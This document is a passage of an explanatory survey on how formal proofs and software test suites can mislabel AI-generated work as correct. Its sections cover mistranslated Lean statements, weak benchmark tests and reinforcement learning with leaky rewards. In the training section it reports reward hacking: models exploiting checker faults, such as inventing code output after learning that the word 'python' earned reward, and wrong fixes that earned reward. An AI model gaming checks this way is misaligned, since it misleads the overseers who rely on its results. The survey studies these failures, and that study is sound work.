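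If that review is right, the new models' error rate on these statements could be just a few percent. The rate is uncertain because nobody reviewed the translations that GPT-5.2 accepted. When an expert checked a sample of the older agent's accepted translations, 3 of 70 were wrong. Claude Opus 5.5 was also reviewing some of its own work, and the models may have seen the textbooks in training, since they are freely available online.

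Translation accuracy is much lower on harder material. *MathAtlas* (Patel, Arias and Babayan, 2026) collected about 52,000 items from 103 graduate textbooks. The strongest systems tested in May translated at most 9.8% of the theorems correctly. On 700 items that depend on long chains of earlier definitions, the best result was 2.6%. Later models would probably score higher, but long chains of definitions give a translator more chances to go wrong and a reviewer more to check.

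## Research theorems whose formal statement differs from the claim

In late November 2025, Aristotle, an AI prover from the company Harmonic, proved a Lean version of Erdős problem 124 on its own. The problem dates from the 1990s and was listed as open on the mathematician Thomas Bloom's website, which collects questions that Paul Erdős asked. Aristotle's proof is correct, but the question has two versions, and the proof settles only the easier one.

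### Two versions of Erdős problem 124

Both versions concern sums of numbers whose digits in some base are all 0 or 1. In base 3, the first few such numbers are 1, 3, 4, 9 and 10, each a sum of different powers of 3. Given several bases, all at least 3, a sum includes at most one such number from each base. With bases 3, 4 and 7, for example, 35 = 13 + 21 + 1, because 13 is 111 in base 3 and 21 is 111 in base 4.

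Erdős asked whether every sufficiently large whole number is a sum of this kind when the fractions 1/(d − 1), added over all the bases d, total at least 1. Bases 3, 4 and 7 just meet this condition, since 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/6 = 1.

Google DeepMind's *Erdős Problem 124* gives both versions in Lean. In the easier one, which Erdős published in 1997, a sum may use the smallest power of each base, d⁰ = 1. In the harder one, from *Complete sequences of sets of integer powers* (Burr, Erdös and colleagues, 1996), every number taken from base d must be divisible by dᵏ, where k is at least 1, which excludes 1. The bases must also have no common factor, because if they were all even, for instance, every sum would be even.

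The 1s make the problem easy, as a short argument shows:

1. List all the powers of all the bases in increasing order. Suppose the powers before some entry M add up to S, and that sums of them already give every whole number from 0 to S. If M is at most S + 1, including M extends the range to S + M without leaving a gap.
2. For each base d, the powers before M are 1, d, d² and so on. They add up to (q − 1)/(d − 1), where q is the next power of d. Since q is at least M, the total is at least (M − 1)/(d − 1).
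3. Adding this over all the bases gives S ≥ M − 1, because the fractions 1/(d − 1) come to at least 1. So M is never too large, and no gap ever appears.

Without the 1s, the same calculation for bases 3, 4 and 7 gives only S ≥ M − 4, three short of the bound required for the argument.

The general principle in step 1 is Brown's criterion. The mathematician Terence Tao said that Erdős had left out a key hypothesis, which made the problem a consequence of this known result, according to Mindplex's *Harmonic’s AI Aristotle claims solution to historic math puzzle*. In *Erdos 124 AI Solution*, an online discussion started by Nguyễn (2025), Bloom similarly suggested that Erdős may have had the harder version in mind and miswritten it in 1997, though he called this pure speculation. Bloom also doubted that many people had seriously tried the easier version, which he put at the level of a competition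 problem.

The Lean statement accurately translated what Erdős had published, but the name "Erdős problem 124" covers two claims, one from 1996 and one from 1997. Aristotle's proof justifies the label "true" for the 1997 version but not for the 1996 version.

In Problem 707, the error was in the translation itself. Its solvers found a Lean statement of the problem in Formal Conjectures, Google DeepMind's collection of open problems. They wrote in their paper, quoted in Zulip Chat Archive (2025), that the statement was "incorrect for a subtle reason".

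Such cases are probably over-represented among the open problems that AI solves. If a company runs a prover on hundreds of conjectures, the prover will tend to succeed first on those whose literal wording is easier than intended. In Nguyễn's discussion, Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician who works with Lean, asked that someone who knew the Erdős problems confirm the statement "before everyone goes crazy".

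### Lean code that leaves out the main theorem

The mismatch can be much more obvious than in problem 124. About 290 of the theorems that OpenAI released in October 2026 came with Lean code. Buzzard, who writes the blog Xena, found that for around 38 of them the code does not state the paper's main theorem. In some cases it proves only intermediate results. OpenAI had never said that the code stated the main theorems, and Buzzard's impression is that the company published while some of the formal versions were incomplete.

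Paper 194 of the release, for example, proves Lech's conjecture with no restriction on dimension or characteristic. The conjecture, which dates from 1960, is that a ring's multiplicity cannot go down when one passes to a larger ring in a certain well-behaved way. Multiplicity is a whole number that measures how badly behaved a ring is at a point. The main theorem in the Lean file, however, is Corollary 5.4 of the paper, not Lech's conjecture. Buzzard calls the corollary already an impressive achievement.

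Comparator would not have caught this, because the user supplies the trusted statement. If that statement is Corollary 5.4, a proof of Corollary 5.4 passes. A script that labeled each paper's title "true" whenever the Lean code passed would have given about 13% of the 290 theorems a label with no formal support. Those labels may well be right, but the evidence for them would be the written proofs.

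Weak evidence suggests that the papers with Lean code are more reliable. OpenAI withdrew three papers over a sign error, and none of the three had Lean code. But more than half of all the papers lacked it, so three picked at random would all have lacked it about one time in six. The three withdrawn papers also shared a single error, so they are not independent cases.

Buzzard says anyone judging AI-generated Lean code should ask first whether the Lean statement matches the informal one, and then whether the code compiles. Checking that a large project compiles can be hard. When Anthropic asked him to look at its 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, his computer ran out of memory. He told the company he could make no claims about the proof until he had seen it compile, and Anthropic lent him a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

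Code that compiles can still contain the faults described in earlier sections, so Lean's manual recommends running lean4checker, which replays the stored proofs, as a routine part of automated testing. Neither lean4checker nor Comparator helps answer Buzzard's first question.

### Statements that are hard to read

An expert can often answer the first question at a glance. Buzzard gives a two-line Lean version of Fermat's Last Theorem, in which aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for natural numbers a, b and c when n is at least 3. In Lean the natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false, as anyone who knows both Lean and the theorem would notice.

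Reading a formal statement takes much longer when the theorem uses concepts that Mathlib lacks. Each missing concept needs a definition, which usually relies on further definitions, and an error in any of them can change what the theorem means.

| Statement | Code a reader may have to check | Why it is so long |
|---|---|---|
| Fermat's Last Theorem | 2 lines | Mathlib has everything needed |
| Hodge conjecture | Over 10,000 lines | Mathlib lacks the cycle class map, among other things |
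| Classification of finite simple groups | About 5,600 lines | Mathlib lacks most of the sporadic groups |

The last row comes from a proof that the company Axiom announced. Finite simple groups are the building blocks of all finite groups. The theorem is that each of them belongs to one of several infinite families or is one of 26 exceptions called the sporadic groups. The Lean file that states the theorem imports over 250,000 lines from Tau Ceti, an AI-written library, and someone has to pick out the 5,600 that contain the relevant definitions. By mid-November, Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the definitions of the sporadic groups carefully.

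Using other AI models to check the definitions has failed at least once on a large scale. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) describes a project in which Meta reported translating 26 mathematics textbooks into about 45,000 Lean declarations, with AI models doing most of the checking for faithfulness. Meta's paper reported that 56% of the statements in one book had been formalized, but Jack McCarthy, a Lean user, could not find one without a fatal error. Another Lean user, Brian Nugent, looked at a book on algebraic geometry and found that the system had succeeded on the material already in Mathlib and failed on the rest.

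### Is a successful proof evidence that the statement is right?

Axiom's system proved the classification theorem, and Buzzard thinks this is strong evidence that the statement is correct, even though nobody had checked the definitions behind it. Most errors in stating a true theorem make it false, and a false statement can't be proved unless the kernel is faulty. For example, the misstated version of Fermat's Last Theorem compiles as a statement, but nobody could prove it.

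Attempting the proof can expose some errors in the formal statement of the classification of finite simple groups. Suppose the Lean definition of the Monster, the largest sporadic group, accidentally described some other group. The list would then omit the real Monster, which is a finite simple group, so the formal theorem would be false and the proof would have failed.

But if the definition of the Monster were so loose that many groups met it, the list would include those groups as well as all the correct ones. The theorem would still be true, and it would be easier to prove. If every group met the definition, the whole classification would be trivial. So although a successful proof is good evidence that the statement is not too strong, it is poor evidence that the statement is not too weak.

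How much evidence a proof provides also depends on how hard the correct statement is to prove. Suppose an AI system translates 100 true theorems into Lean, and 70 of the translations are faithful, 20 are accidentally false and 10 are accidentally weakened.

| | Faithful statements proved | Weakened statements proved | Share of proved statements that are faithful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy theorems | 70 of 70 | 10 of 10 | 88% |
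| Hard theorems | 7 of 70 | 10 of 10 | 41% |

For the easy theorems, a proof raises the chance that the formal statement is faithful from 70% to 88%. For the hard ones, a proof lowers the chance to 41%, because the prover proves every weakened statement but only a tenth of the faithful ones. Erdős problem 124 fits the hard case. A very short proof of a long-standing problem is a reason to recheck the formal statement.

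A test of Aristotle suggests that a proof can add little evidence that a formal statement has the right meaning. In *From 67% to 97%*, a user named igorrivin (2026) reports giving Aristotle 823 problems from a classic analysis textbook by Pólya and Szegő. It produced a complete, compiling proof for 97.6% of them, but only 67.3% of the formal statements had the right meaning. Even if Aristotle proved all of those, a proof would raise the chance that a statement has the right meaning only from 67.3% to 69%.

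Aristotle wrote both the statements and the proofs in that test, so it could have chosen statements it could prove. Buzzard's inference is safer when someone else fixes the statement before the proof search begins. It is safer still when the proof follows the known human argument, because an accidental shortcut would visibly skip part of that argument. Buzzard's inference can't be applied to the formal Hodge conjecture, which comes without a proof.

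The inference works badly for labels of "false", because a mistranslation can turn a true claim into a formal statement that is refutable. Lean would accept a disproof of the misstated Fermat's Last Theorem, and most of the 22 refuted benchmark statements described in the previous section were also mistranslations. The formal statements behind claims labelled "false" therefore need closer reading.

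### The Navier–Stokes dispute

On September 8, 2026, OpenAI announced a proof that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can blow up. In a blowup, the fluid's speed grows without limit in a finite time. The written proof, *Finite time blowup for Navier–Stokes*, constructs such a flow for every positive viscosity. The fluid starts at rest, and its total kinetic energy stays bounded. OpenAI also published a Lean version.

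The Lean proof establishes the formal theorem, but people disagree about whether that theorem answers the right question and what the proof shows about the written argument.

The first disagreement resembles the one over problem 124. OpenAI's flow starts at rest, so it needs an external force to set it moving. The Clay Mathematics Institute's official million-dollar problem allows such a force under option C. Howlett, in *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?*, reports that most experts care about the equations without a force, and that three mathematicians have since proved that OpenAI's method cannot be extended to that case. "The Navier–Stokes equations can blow up" is therefore correctly labelled true if it refers to the official problem, but the label is unsupported if a reader takes the sentence to be about a fluid with no external force.

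In the second disagreement, Bastounis and colleagues accept that the Lean proof shows the theorem is correct, but argue that it differs from the written proof and so doesn't guarantee that the written proof is right.

In one example, a user gave GPT-6 Astra an incorrect proof that the polynomial x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1, and asked for a Lean version of the argument. The proof factored the polynomial as (x − 1)(x + 1)², but the correct factorization is (x − 1)²(x + 1). The model returned a valid Lean proof that used the correct factorization. Lean's acceptance shows that the inequality is true, but someone who took it as a check of the original argument would have been misled.

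They found two mismatches of a subtler kind in the Navier–Stokes proof.

Lemma 8.6 concerns a function G whose derivative in a fixed direction is a given smooth function F of two variables. In the paper, bounds on the derivatives of F up to order m + 4 give bounds on the derivatives of G up to order m. The closest Lean theorem needs bounds on the derivatives of F up to order m + 5.

The difference comes from how each proof adds up the waves of different frequencies k that make up F. Undoing the derivative can magnify a wave by a factor of about k, and differentiating the answer m times magnifies it by kᵐ. If the derivatives of F up to order m + 4 are bounded, each wave in F has strength at most about 1/kᵐ⁺⁴, so it contributes at most about 1/k³ to the result. In two dimensions, the sum of 1/k³ over all the waves is finite. The Lean proof uses 1/k⁴ instead, which also has a finite sum but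 requires the extra derivative.

The paper's sharper bound therefore looks correct, and the Lean proof seems to contain a cruder version of the same estimate. The cruder version requires one more derivative of F, but this matters little because F has derivatives of every order, and the Lean proof still reaches the final theorem.

Another part of the proof, which shows that two solutions must be the same, needs a bound on the effect of pressure near the edge of a large region. The Lean proof uses a different argument for this than the paper does. Inequality 10.19 in the paper bounds the effect using only the size of the difference between the two solutions. The Lean bound also depends on how sharply that difference varies from place to place, and the paper's bound cannot be recovered from the Lean bound.

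The two arguments also differ. The paper cites a known theorem about an operator called the Riesz transform. The Lean proof instead uses a simpler fact about the same operator, but this introduces an extra derivative. This mismatch is more serious than the first because Lean has checked neither the printed inequality nor the reasoning behind it.

None of this shows that the written proof contains an error. Reed's (2026) news report is titled *Anders Hansen spots m+4 to m+5 shift in Openai Navier-stokes Proof Error*, but it quotes Hansen as saying that the team does not call the written proof either wrong or correct. Fabian Circelli complains, "This formalisation process is trying to replace peer review."

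OpenAI's page accompanying the code describes it as a formalization of the "results presented in" the paper. That is accurate for the main theorem, which the Lean proof establishes, but less accurate if "results" includes every numbered lemma.

The main theorem is still usable as a labeled example, but the lemmas are riskier. A long paper contains dozens of them, and someone collecting labels might pair each one with the nearest Lean theorem and record it as true. Lemma 8.6 would then be labeled true even though Lean had checked only a weaker claim. Such mismatches may be quick to find, at least for someone who knows where to look. When Bastounis and colleagues showed GPT-6 Astra each of the two passages that worried them, it described the discrepancy in less than four minutes. This doesn't show how many mismatches it would find without being told where to look.

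Bastounis and colleagues also prove that no translator into formal language can always answer and never be wrong. Suppose a textbook defines n as the smallest number for which a certain polynomial equation has no solution in natural numbers. It then sets r = 1/(n + 1) and remarks that (r + 1)² = r² + 2r + 1. The remark is trivial if n exists and meaningless if it does not, so a faithful translator has to know which is the case. No algorithm can always decide this for equations with nine or more unknowns, even with a device that solves the halting problem, the question of whether a given program ever stops. More elaborate definitions make the task harder without limit. Lean accepts the remark even when it is meaningless, because its function for the smallest member of a set returns 0 when the set is empty. The theorem does not estimate how often translations of ordinary mathematics fail, and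 human translators face the same problem.

A later paper, *Unit* (2026), accepts that no computation can guarantee a faithful translation in general and tries to make the comparison easier for people. It proposes writing the informal proof in more detail than usual, so that each lemma or step corresponds to a declaration in the formal proof and each intermediate claim to a visible point in it. The software also reports where the formal proof had to expand a definition, and a reader can compare these reports with the text. *Unit* acknowledges that even if the reports match the text, this would not prove that the two arguments are the same, so a person has to read both.

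## Tests for short programs that pass wrong answers

A wrong program can pass correct tests, as the two-number program did in the first section. Another example is the function below, which is supposed to return the numbers that two lists have in common, in increasing order and without repeats. It is a simplified version of a ChatGPT answer that Liu, Xia and colleagues (2023) printed in *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?*

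```python
def common(l1, l2):
    both = set(l1) & set(l2)
    both = sorted(both)
    both = set(both)
    return list(both)
```

These three tests come from HumanEval, a widely used set of 164 short Python tasks:

| First list | Second list | Correct answer | Function's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 3, 2, 8 | empty | empty | empty |
| 5, 3, 2, 8 | 3, 2 | 2, 3 | 2, 3 |
| 4, 3, 2, 8 | 3, 2, 4 | 2, 3, 4 | 2, 3, 4 |

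The function passes all three tests, but its fourth line wrongly turns the sorted list back into a set, and Python's sets do not keep their elements in order. In the usual version of Python, a small set has eight slots, and a whole number goes into the slot that matches its remainder after division by eight, so 2, 3 and 4 happen to come out in order. If both lists are 6, 8, 1, the 8 goes into slot 0 and comes out first, so the function returns 8, 1, 6 instead of 1, 6, 8.

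A failed test shows that a program is wrong, provided the expected output is right, but passing any finite number of tests cannot show that a program is right. Someone could always write a program that gives the expected outputs for the tested inputs and wrong outputs for all others.

Adding random inputs may help little when a program fails only on rare kinds of input. *HARDTESTGEN* (He, Choi and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a program that adds up distances in a tree of connected points. The program is too slow if the tree is one long chain, but randomly generated trees are almost never chains, so it would probably pass random tests.

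### Early measurements

AlphaCode was a DeepMind system for programming contests, in which people write programs to solve a described problem and a website runs them on hidden tests. *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* (2022) reports how often wrong programs passed the tests in three sets of problems. For each set, the researchers randomly picked 50 problems on which a small version of AlphaCode had passed the tests, and read one passing program for each problem.

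| Problem set | Average tests per problem | Passing programs that were wrong | Wrong or too slow |
|---|---|---|---|
| APPS | 21 | 60% | 70% |
| HumanEval | 8 | 30% | Not measured |
| CodeContests before improvements | 12 | 62% | 88% |
| CodeContests as released | 204 | 4% | 46% |

To improve CodeContests, its own set, DeepMind made new test inputs by slightly changing existing ones, such as by adding one to a number or swapping two characters. It kept a new input only if 30 correct programs all gave the same output for it. It also dropped evaluation problems that still had too few tests. The 4% in the last row is two programs out of 50, so the true rate could plausibly have been as high as 13%. Contest problems also set a time limit, so a slow program does not meet its specification. Someone who labeled programs as meeting their specifications because they passed these tests would have been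 wrong almost half the time.

These percentages depend on the programs as well as on the tests. Suppose a suite passes every correct program and 1% of wrong ones. If 500 of 1,000 programs are correct, the suite passes all 500 and about 5 wrong ones, so about 1% of the passing programs are wrong. If only 5 of the 1,000 are correct, it passes all 5 and about 10 wrong ones, so about two thirds of the passing programs are wrong. The small AlphaCode model was in the second situation, since it had up to a million attempts at each CodeContests problem. Weakened theorem statements have the same effect when the real theorem is hard to prove.

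In 2023 Liu and colleagues released EvalPlus, a tool that adds tests to existing benchmarks. They asked ChatGPT for about 30 difficult inputs for each HumanEval task and altered these automatically to get many more. The resulting benchmark, HumanEval+, averages 764 tests per task, compared with 9.6 in the original. GPT-4's score fell from 88.4% to 76.2% because about 20 of its 145 passing programs failed the new tests. Two open-source models that had scored no better than ChatGPT on the original tests beat it on the new ones.

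EvalPlus runs a reference program to find the expected output for each new input, so Liu and colleagues also had to check HumanEval's reference programs. They found mistakes in 18 of the 164. One program was supposed to recognize valid dates but rejected 31 December because its author had left out a pair of brackets. None of the original tests used such a date. If EvalPlus had taken its expected output from this program, a new test using that date would have failed every correct program.

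The scores from 2022 and 2023 are now mainly of historical interest, but researchers still use HumanEval+ and MBPP+, a similar extension of Mostly Basic Python Problems (MBPP). Since 2025 they have also built several larger collections for contest problems, including CodeContests+, Klear-CodeTest and HardTests. HardTests, by He and colleagues, has 26,600 problems. A language model writes programs that generate the test inputs, some of them aimed at particular wrong approaches, and human-written solutions supply the expected outputs. The share of passing programs that are correct is about 11 percentage points higher on average than with earlier tests.

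### An audit of AtCoder's official tests

Researchers had to write many of these tests because contest sites often do not publish their official ones in full. Experts write the official tests, and both contestants and data set builders treat the results as final. In August 2026, Xie, Xie and colleagues checked the official tests for 106 problems from AtCoder, a Japanese contest site (*Coding Agents as Test-Suite Auditors*).

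For each problem, the researchers took the first 200 C++ programs that AtCoder had accepted, or all of them if there were fewer. This gave 20,375 programs, or 8.9% of the accepted C++ programs for those problems. Five AI coding agents then wrote new tests, with up to 50 inputs per problem. Each agent saw the problem and one correct human solution, but not the official tests or the programs being audited. The researchers looked most closely at the work of OpenAI's Codex running GPT-5.4, which usually wrote some wrong solutions of its own and searched for inputs on which their outputs differed from the correct solution's.

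An accepted program that fails a new test may be correct, since the new test may be wrong. Xie and colleagues guarded against this in several ways:

- **Expected outputs.** They ran eight accepted human solutions on each input and took the majority answer. If a large group of other accepted programs disagreed with it, they investigated further, for instance by trying every possibility with a slow but simple program.
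- **Legal inputs.** A problem might promise that a list contains no repeats, and a program that fails on a list with repeats has done nothing wrong. For each problem, a language model wrote a checker for such promises. It worked from the problem description and did not see the inputs it would later judge.
- **Problems with one answer.** They excluded problems that allow several correct outputs, so an unusual but valid answer could not count as a failure.

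The table shows what happened to the programs that only Codex's tests flagged.

| Step | Programs |
|---|---|
| Failed Codex's tests but showed no wrong answer or crash on the official ones | 746 |
| Removed because the official tests caught them as too slow | 10 |
| Removed because the failure did not recur reliably | 7 |
| Removed because the expected output was wrong | 125 |
| Removed because of harmless rounding differences | 15 |
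| Verified as buggy | 589 |

The 589 programs are 2.9% of the sample and come from 74 of the 106 problems. 545 of the programs gave a wrong answer and 44 crashed. One program looks for repeated pieces of text but doesn't update its record of the longest repeat while processing the first letter, so it answers 0 for the text "aa" instead of 1.

Of the 125 programs with a wrong expected output, 123 came from a single problem. On that problem, the majority answer from the eight human solutions differed from the answer given by most of a larger group of 200 accepted programs. If Xie and colleagues had stopped at eight solutions, they would have labeled 123 correct programs wrong. A majority vote gives little protection when the solutions share the same mistake.

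The researchers also tested the final list. New solutions, written without access to the expected outputs, agreed with all of them. In a separate check of a random sample of 163 flagged programs, none was correct. If more than about 2.3% of all flagged programs were correct, a sample with none would be unlikely.

Together, the five agents found 906 buggy programs, or 4.4% of the sample. The check for legal inputs had removed another 1,094 programs. The researchers did not look for legal inputs on which those programs fail, so some may also be buggy, and 4.4% is a minimum for this sample. The figure may not apply to AtCoder as a whole, since the sample contains early submissions to selected problems.

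The official tests were still slightly better overall than any agent's tests. They caught 93.6% of the programs known to give wrong answers or crash, compared with 91.9% to 93.2% for the agents' tests and 82.7% for randomly generated inputs. The official tests and the agents' tests miss different programs, so using both gives better labels than using either alone.

In a second experiment, Xie and colleagues collected 63 wrong programs that AI models had written for recent problems from Codeforces, another contest site. All 63 passed the sample tests that the site shows to contestants. With 50 inputs per problem, a coding agent's tests caught 95% of the programs. A reproduction of the CodeContests+ method caught 81%, and AlphaCode's method of altering existing inputs caught 51%. The experiment included only programs that at least one of the methods had caught, so these figures compare the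 methods but do not measure how many wrong programs escaped all of them.

### An experiment on training with weak tests

AI developers use test suites as rewards in reinforcement learning, just as DeepSeek used Lean's proof checks to train its provers. If a suite passes a wrong program, it does so every time, so a model could learn to write that program. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, July 2026) reports an experiment on how much harm this does. Zhang preregistered the main hypotheses and analyses.

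The experiment had two arms. Both trained Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct, a small model for writing code, on the same 250 MBPP tasks with the same settings. Each arm had five runs of 400 training steps. The only difference was the reward:

- In the "leaky" arm, a program earned a reward if it passed MBPP's original tests, of which there are about three per task.
- In the "hardened" arm, it earned a reward if it passed MBPP+'s extra tests, of which there are about 105 per task. These replaced the original tests.

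The main outcome was the models' success on 292 tasks they had not trained on, 128 from MBPP and 164 from HumanEval. Zhang scored both arms with the extra tests and had decided in advance to count a difference below 1.5 percentage points as acceptable. Zhang also measured how often the leaky arm rewarded programs that failed the extra tests, and whether this became more common during training.

The hardened arm finished only 0.20 points ahead, and the upper 95% confidence bound on the difference was 0.75 points. About 15% of the programs rewarded in the leaky arm failed the extra tests, and this share did not clearly rise. However, the weak tests made training look more successful than it was, because the leaky arm's average reward was 8.37 points higher than the hardened arm's.

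The scoring method makes the small difference more convincing. If the extra tests have peculiarities, the hardened arm had a chance to learn them, which should have widened its lead. But neither arm learned much. Their scores on the new tasks rose by only about two points in total, and the experiment does not rule out a loss of 0.75 points, which would be more than a third of that gain.

Zhang repeated the experiment with small DeepSeek and Llama models and later trained both for 800 steps. The share of rewards going to apparently wrong programs did not grow for either model. The evidence is stronger for the DeepSeek model, because the Llama experiment would probably have missed a rise of four points.

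The models seem to have kept making mistakes they made before training, rather than learning to look for weak tests, since untrained models produced most of the same wrong outputs. Before training, Zhang sampled 16 programs per task and counted how many passed the original tests but failed the extra ones. These counts predicted well which tasks would later reward apparently wrong programs (rank correlation 0.80). On tasks where this check had found a problem, 46% of the rewarded programs failed the extra tests, compared with 2% on the others. Anyone planning to label programs with a test suite could run the same check with little compute.

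### When the stronger tests are wrong

The leaky arm produced 2,821 apparent false accepts, meaning programs that passed the original tests and failed the extra ones. It would be natural to count all of them as wrong. Zhang instead went through every case and looked for other explanations:

- An extra test might reject correct code.
- Its input might break a condition that the task sets.
- It might require a convention that the reference program follows but the task never mentions.
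- The program might have run out of time or memory on the testing machine.

Under the first criteria, 68.84% of the 2,821 programs were really wrong. Further work found more faults in the extra tests, and the share fell to 59.91% and then to 47.57%, or 1,342 programs. The 95% interval is wide, from 36% to 61%, because most of the cases come from a limited number of tasks. The final shares for the other two models were 45% and 63%, though the 63% figure had received the least checking.

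Each correction could only excuse more programs, so the estimate could only fall, and further checking might lower it again. But nobody looked as carefully for programs that the criteria had excused by mistake. Zhang warns that one way to make this mistake is to assume a task's extra tests are broken because programs from all five training runs fail them, when the programs may all reflect the same misunderstanding.

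Of 100 programs that pass the original tests and fail the extra ones, the original tests wrongly label about 48 as correct, and the extra tests may wrongly label as many as 52 as incorrect. Correcting the labels of these programs with the stronger suite therefore makes them no more accurate, and it replaces false accepts with false rejects. Someone who needs only a few labels can discard every program on which the suites disagree, but this removes hard examples, which may be the ones on which the candidate features differ.

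A larger suite can also miss errors that a smaller one catches. For 313 of the 378 tasks in MBPP+, the original and extra tests share no inputs. In the hardened runs, 1.4% of the rewarded programs failed the original tests.

In other cases the task description is ambiguous. Dong (2026), in *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit*, studied 110 programs by Claude Haiku 4.5 that passed the tests shown to the model but failed the hidden tests of HumanEval+ or MBPP+. Reviewers from three groups of AI models found no serious fault in 57 of them. Two AI raters then judged that in 44 of those 57 cases, and in 68 of all 110, the task description did not settle what the program should do. One of the raters was the agent that had run the study, and these ratings were not part of the original plan, so the exact numbers deserve some caution. If they are roughly right, many "incorrect" labels in these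 benchmarks depend on a choice that the task description left open. Erdős problem 124 is similarly ambiguous because two versions share its name.

Having an AI model read the programs only partly solves the problem. In Dong's study, one model read each program eight times. It flagged 30% of the programs that failed the hidden tests and 16% of those that passed. Zhang gave stronger models the easier job of telling actually wrong programs written by the small trained models from correct ones, without running them. Given one program of each kind, GPT-5.6 would rank the wrong one as more suspicious about 96% of the time, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro about 89%.

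DeepSeek-V4-Pro did much worse on programs it had written, scoring 62%, where guessing would give 50%. Bias in favour of its own work was probably not the cause, because another strong model did about as badly on the same programs. When a strong model's wrong program passes the tests, other strong models may also fail to detect the mistake.

### Does training on wrong verdicts do harm?

Zhang's small effect is consistent with some other recent studies and seems to conflict with others. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model on MBPP and deliberately reversed some of the test results. Each group of programs written for the same task had a fixed probability of having all its results reversed. At every rate they tried up to 20%, the final score was within 1 point of the score from training with correct results, and at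 30% it was about 2 points lower. The confidence interval at 20% includes losses of up to 2.9 points.

Simple arithmetic explains much of this. Training compares the programs in a group with one another, so reversing all their results pushes the model in the opposite direction. If the results are reversed with probability p, the average push is (1 − p) − p = 1 − 2p times its normal strength. When p is 30%, the average push is still 40% of normal and in the right direction. The errors cancel out because Plesner and colleagues drew new ones each time the model saw a task. *Rate or Fate?* (2026), a theoretical study of random errors, finds more generally that training still helps as long as the checker is more likely to accept a correct answer than a wrong one, though false accepts often do more damage than false rejects.

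Egashira, Vero and colleagues (*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, 2026) found much larger effects from errors that follow a pattern. They trained models on arithmetic problems and made the checker accept any answer containing a certain word. The last two rows of this table show the resulting scores, as reported in Gupta and Joshi's review of 58 studies (*Checking the Checkers*, 2026).

| Study | Errors in the reward | Effect on real performance |
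|---|---|---|
| Plesner and colleagues | All results for a group reversed at random, 20% of the time | Within 1 point of normal training |
| Zhang | Existing errors in MBPP's original tests | 0.20 points lower than with the extra tests |
| Egashira and colleagues | Random errors | Mostly slower learning with a similar final score |
| Egashira and colleagues | Any answer containing "Certainly" accepted | 64.3%, compared with 85.6% normally |
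| Egashira and colleagues | Any answer containing "python" accepted | 0.6%, compared with 85.6% normally |

The two words had different effects because they led to different habits. A model that learned to begin with "Certainly" mostly went on to do the arithmetic correctly, but the reward gave little signal for further improvement once almost every answer earned it. A model that learned to use "python" wrote code and then made up the code's output. Egashira and colleagues found that the initial error rate did not predict the damage, since performance could collapse even when the checker accepted very few wrong answers at the start.

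Gupta and Joshi conclude that the harm depends mainly on whether the model can find an error and reproduce it. This fits the table but doesn't fully explain Zhang's case, because errors in the MBPP tests also recur every time. The difference is probably how widely a trick applies. The word "python" earned a reward on every problem, so each success made the model more likely to use it on the next one. An MBPP test that misses a special case rewards a particular mistake on one task, and repeating that mistake on other tasks earns no reward. The trick that DeepSeek's small prover found also applied widely, since the "apply?" fault could get proofs of unrelated theorems accepted.

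The number of errors and the difficulty of the tasks probably also matter. He and colleagues report that training with their stronger tests produced better models. On the harder of their contest problems, those tests raised by up to 40 points the share of passing programs that were correct. Zhang's simple tasks left much less room for improvement, particularly since about half of the apparent false accepts were not real. *Finding Side-Effect Loopholes in AppWorld and WorkArena Verifiers* (2026) cites a study in which the model's real ability fell by 7 points after researchers made half of the training checks too lenient.

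These studies do not cover strong models trained for a long time on real tests, which is the case that matters most for labels. Zhang's models had at most 1.5 billion parameters, and Zhang makes no claim about larger ones. According to Gupta and Joshi, 44 of the 46 studies that trained a model used one from the Qwen family, and few trained models with more than 32 billion parameters. A stronger model has a better chance of finding a trick that works on many tasks. Tests for changes to large projects offer more opportunities for such tricks, and *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (2026) found that 324 of 5,016 recorded attempts were wrong fixes that earned a reward.

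Training can work despite wrong verdicts, but using the same verdicts to choose a feature may not. Training averages over many thousands of results, so random errors at a rate of 20% mostly slow it down. At that rate, someone who uses ten labels to choose among features would have two wrong ones on average. Running the tests again would not help, because a suite that misses a bug once will usually miss it every time.

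## Tests for changes to real software projects

Much of a programmer's work is changing existing software. Such changes are harder to test than a short function, because a correct change can take many forms and a wrong one can break distant parts of the project.

### How SWE-bench labels a fix

SWE-bench, a 2023 benchmark, tests AI agents on 12 open-source Python projects. Each task starts from an issue, a report of a bug or missing feature that the project's developers later dealt with. The agent sees the issue and the code from before the fix, then writes a patch, a set of edits to the code.

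The labels come from the developers' own tests. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes two groups:

- **Fail-to-pass tests** fail on the old code and pass after the developers' fix. They check whether the patch resolves the issue.
- **Pass-to-pass tests** pass both before and after the fix. They check whether the patch has broken something that used to work.

A patch counts as correct only if it passes every test in both groups. The agent never sees the tests.

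The developers wrote the new tests to check their own fix, so the tests can depend on choices that another programmer would make differently. In one task, the issue is a request for pyreverse, a tool that draws diagrams of a program's classes, to read Python's type hints. The developers' fix added a function named `get_annotation`, and their test file imports it by that name, which does not appear in the issue. A patch that reads the type hints correctly but has no function called `get_annotation` gets a false reject, because Python reports an import error before any test in the file can run.

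The tests can also miss a case. PolyFit, a function in the plotting library seaborn, fits a curve to pairs of x and y values. Another task is to make it handle missing values, but the developers' test covers only data with missing values in both x and y. *UTBoost* (Yu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes an AI patch that removes the missing values from x and y separately, then reports an error if the two lists have different lengths. The patch fails whenever a value is missing only from x, but it passes the test, so this is a false accept.

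### Correct fixes that fail

In 2024 OpenAI had 93 software developers screen 1,699 SWE-bench tasks, with three reviewing each task. They flagged 61.1% for tests that might reject valid fixes and 38.3% for unclear descriptions. These figures are probably somewhat high, because one serious complaint from any of the three was enough to flag a task. OpenAI then chose 500 tasks without serious complaints and released them as SWE-bench Verified.

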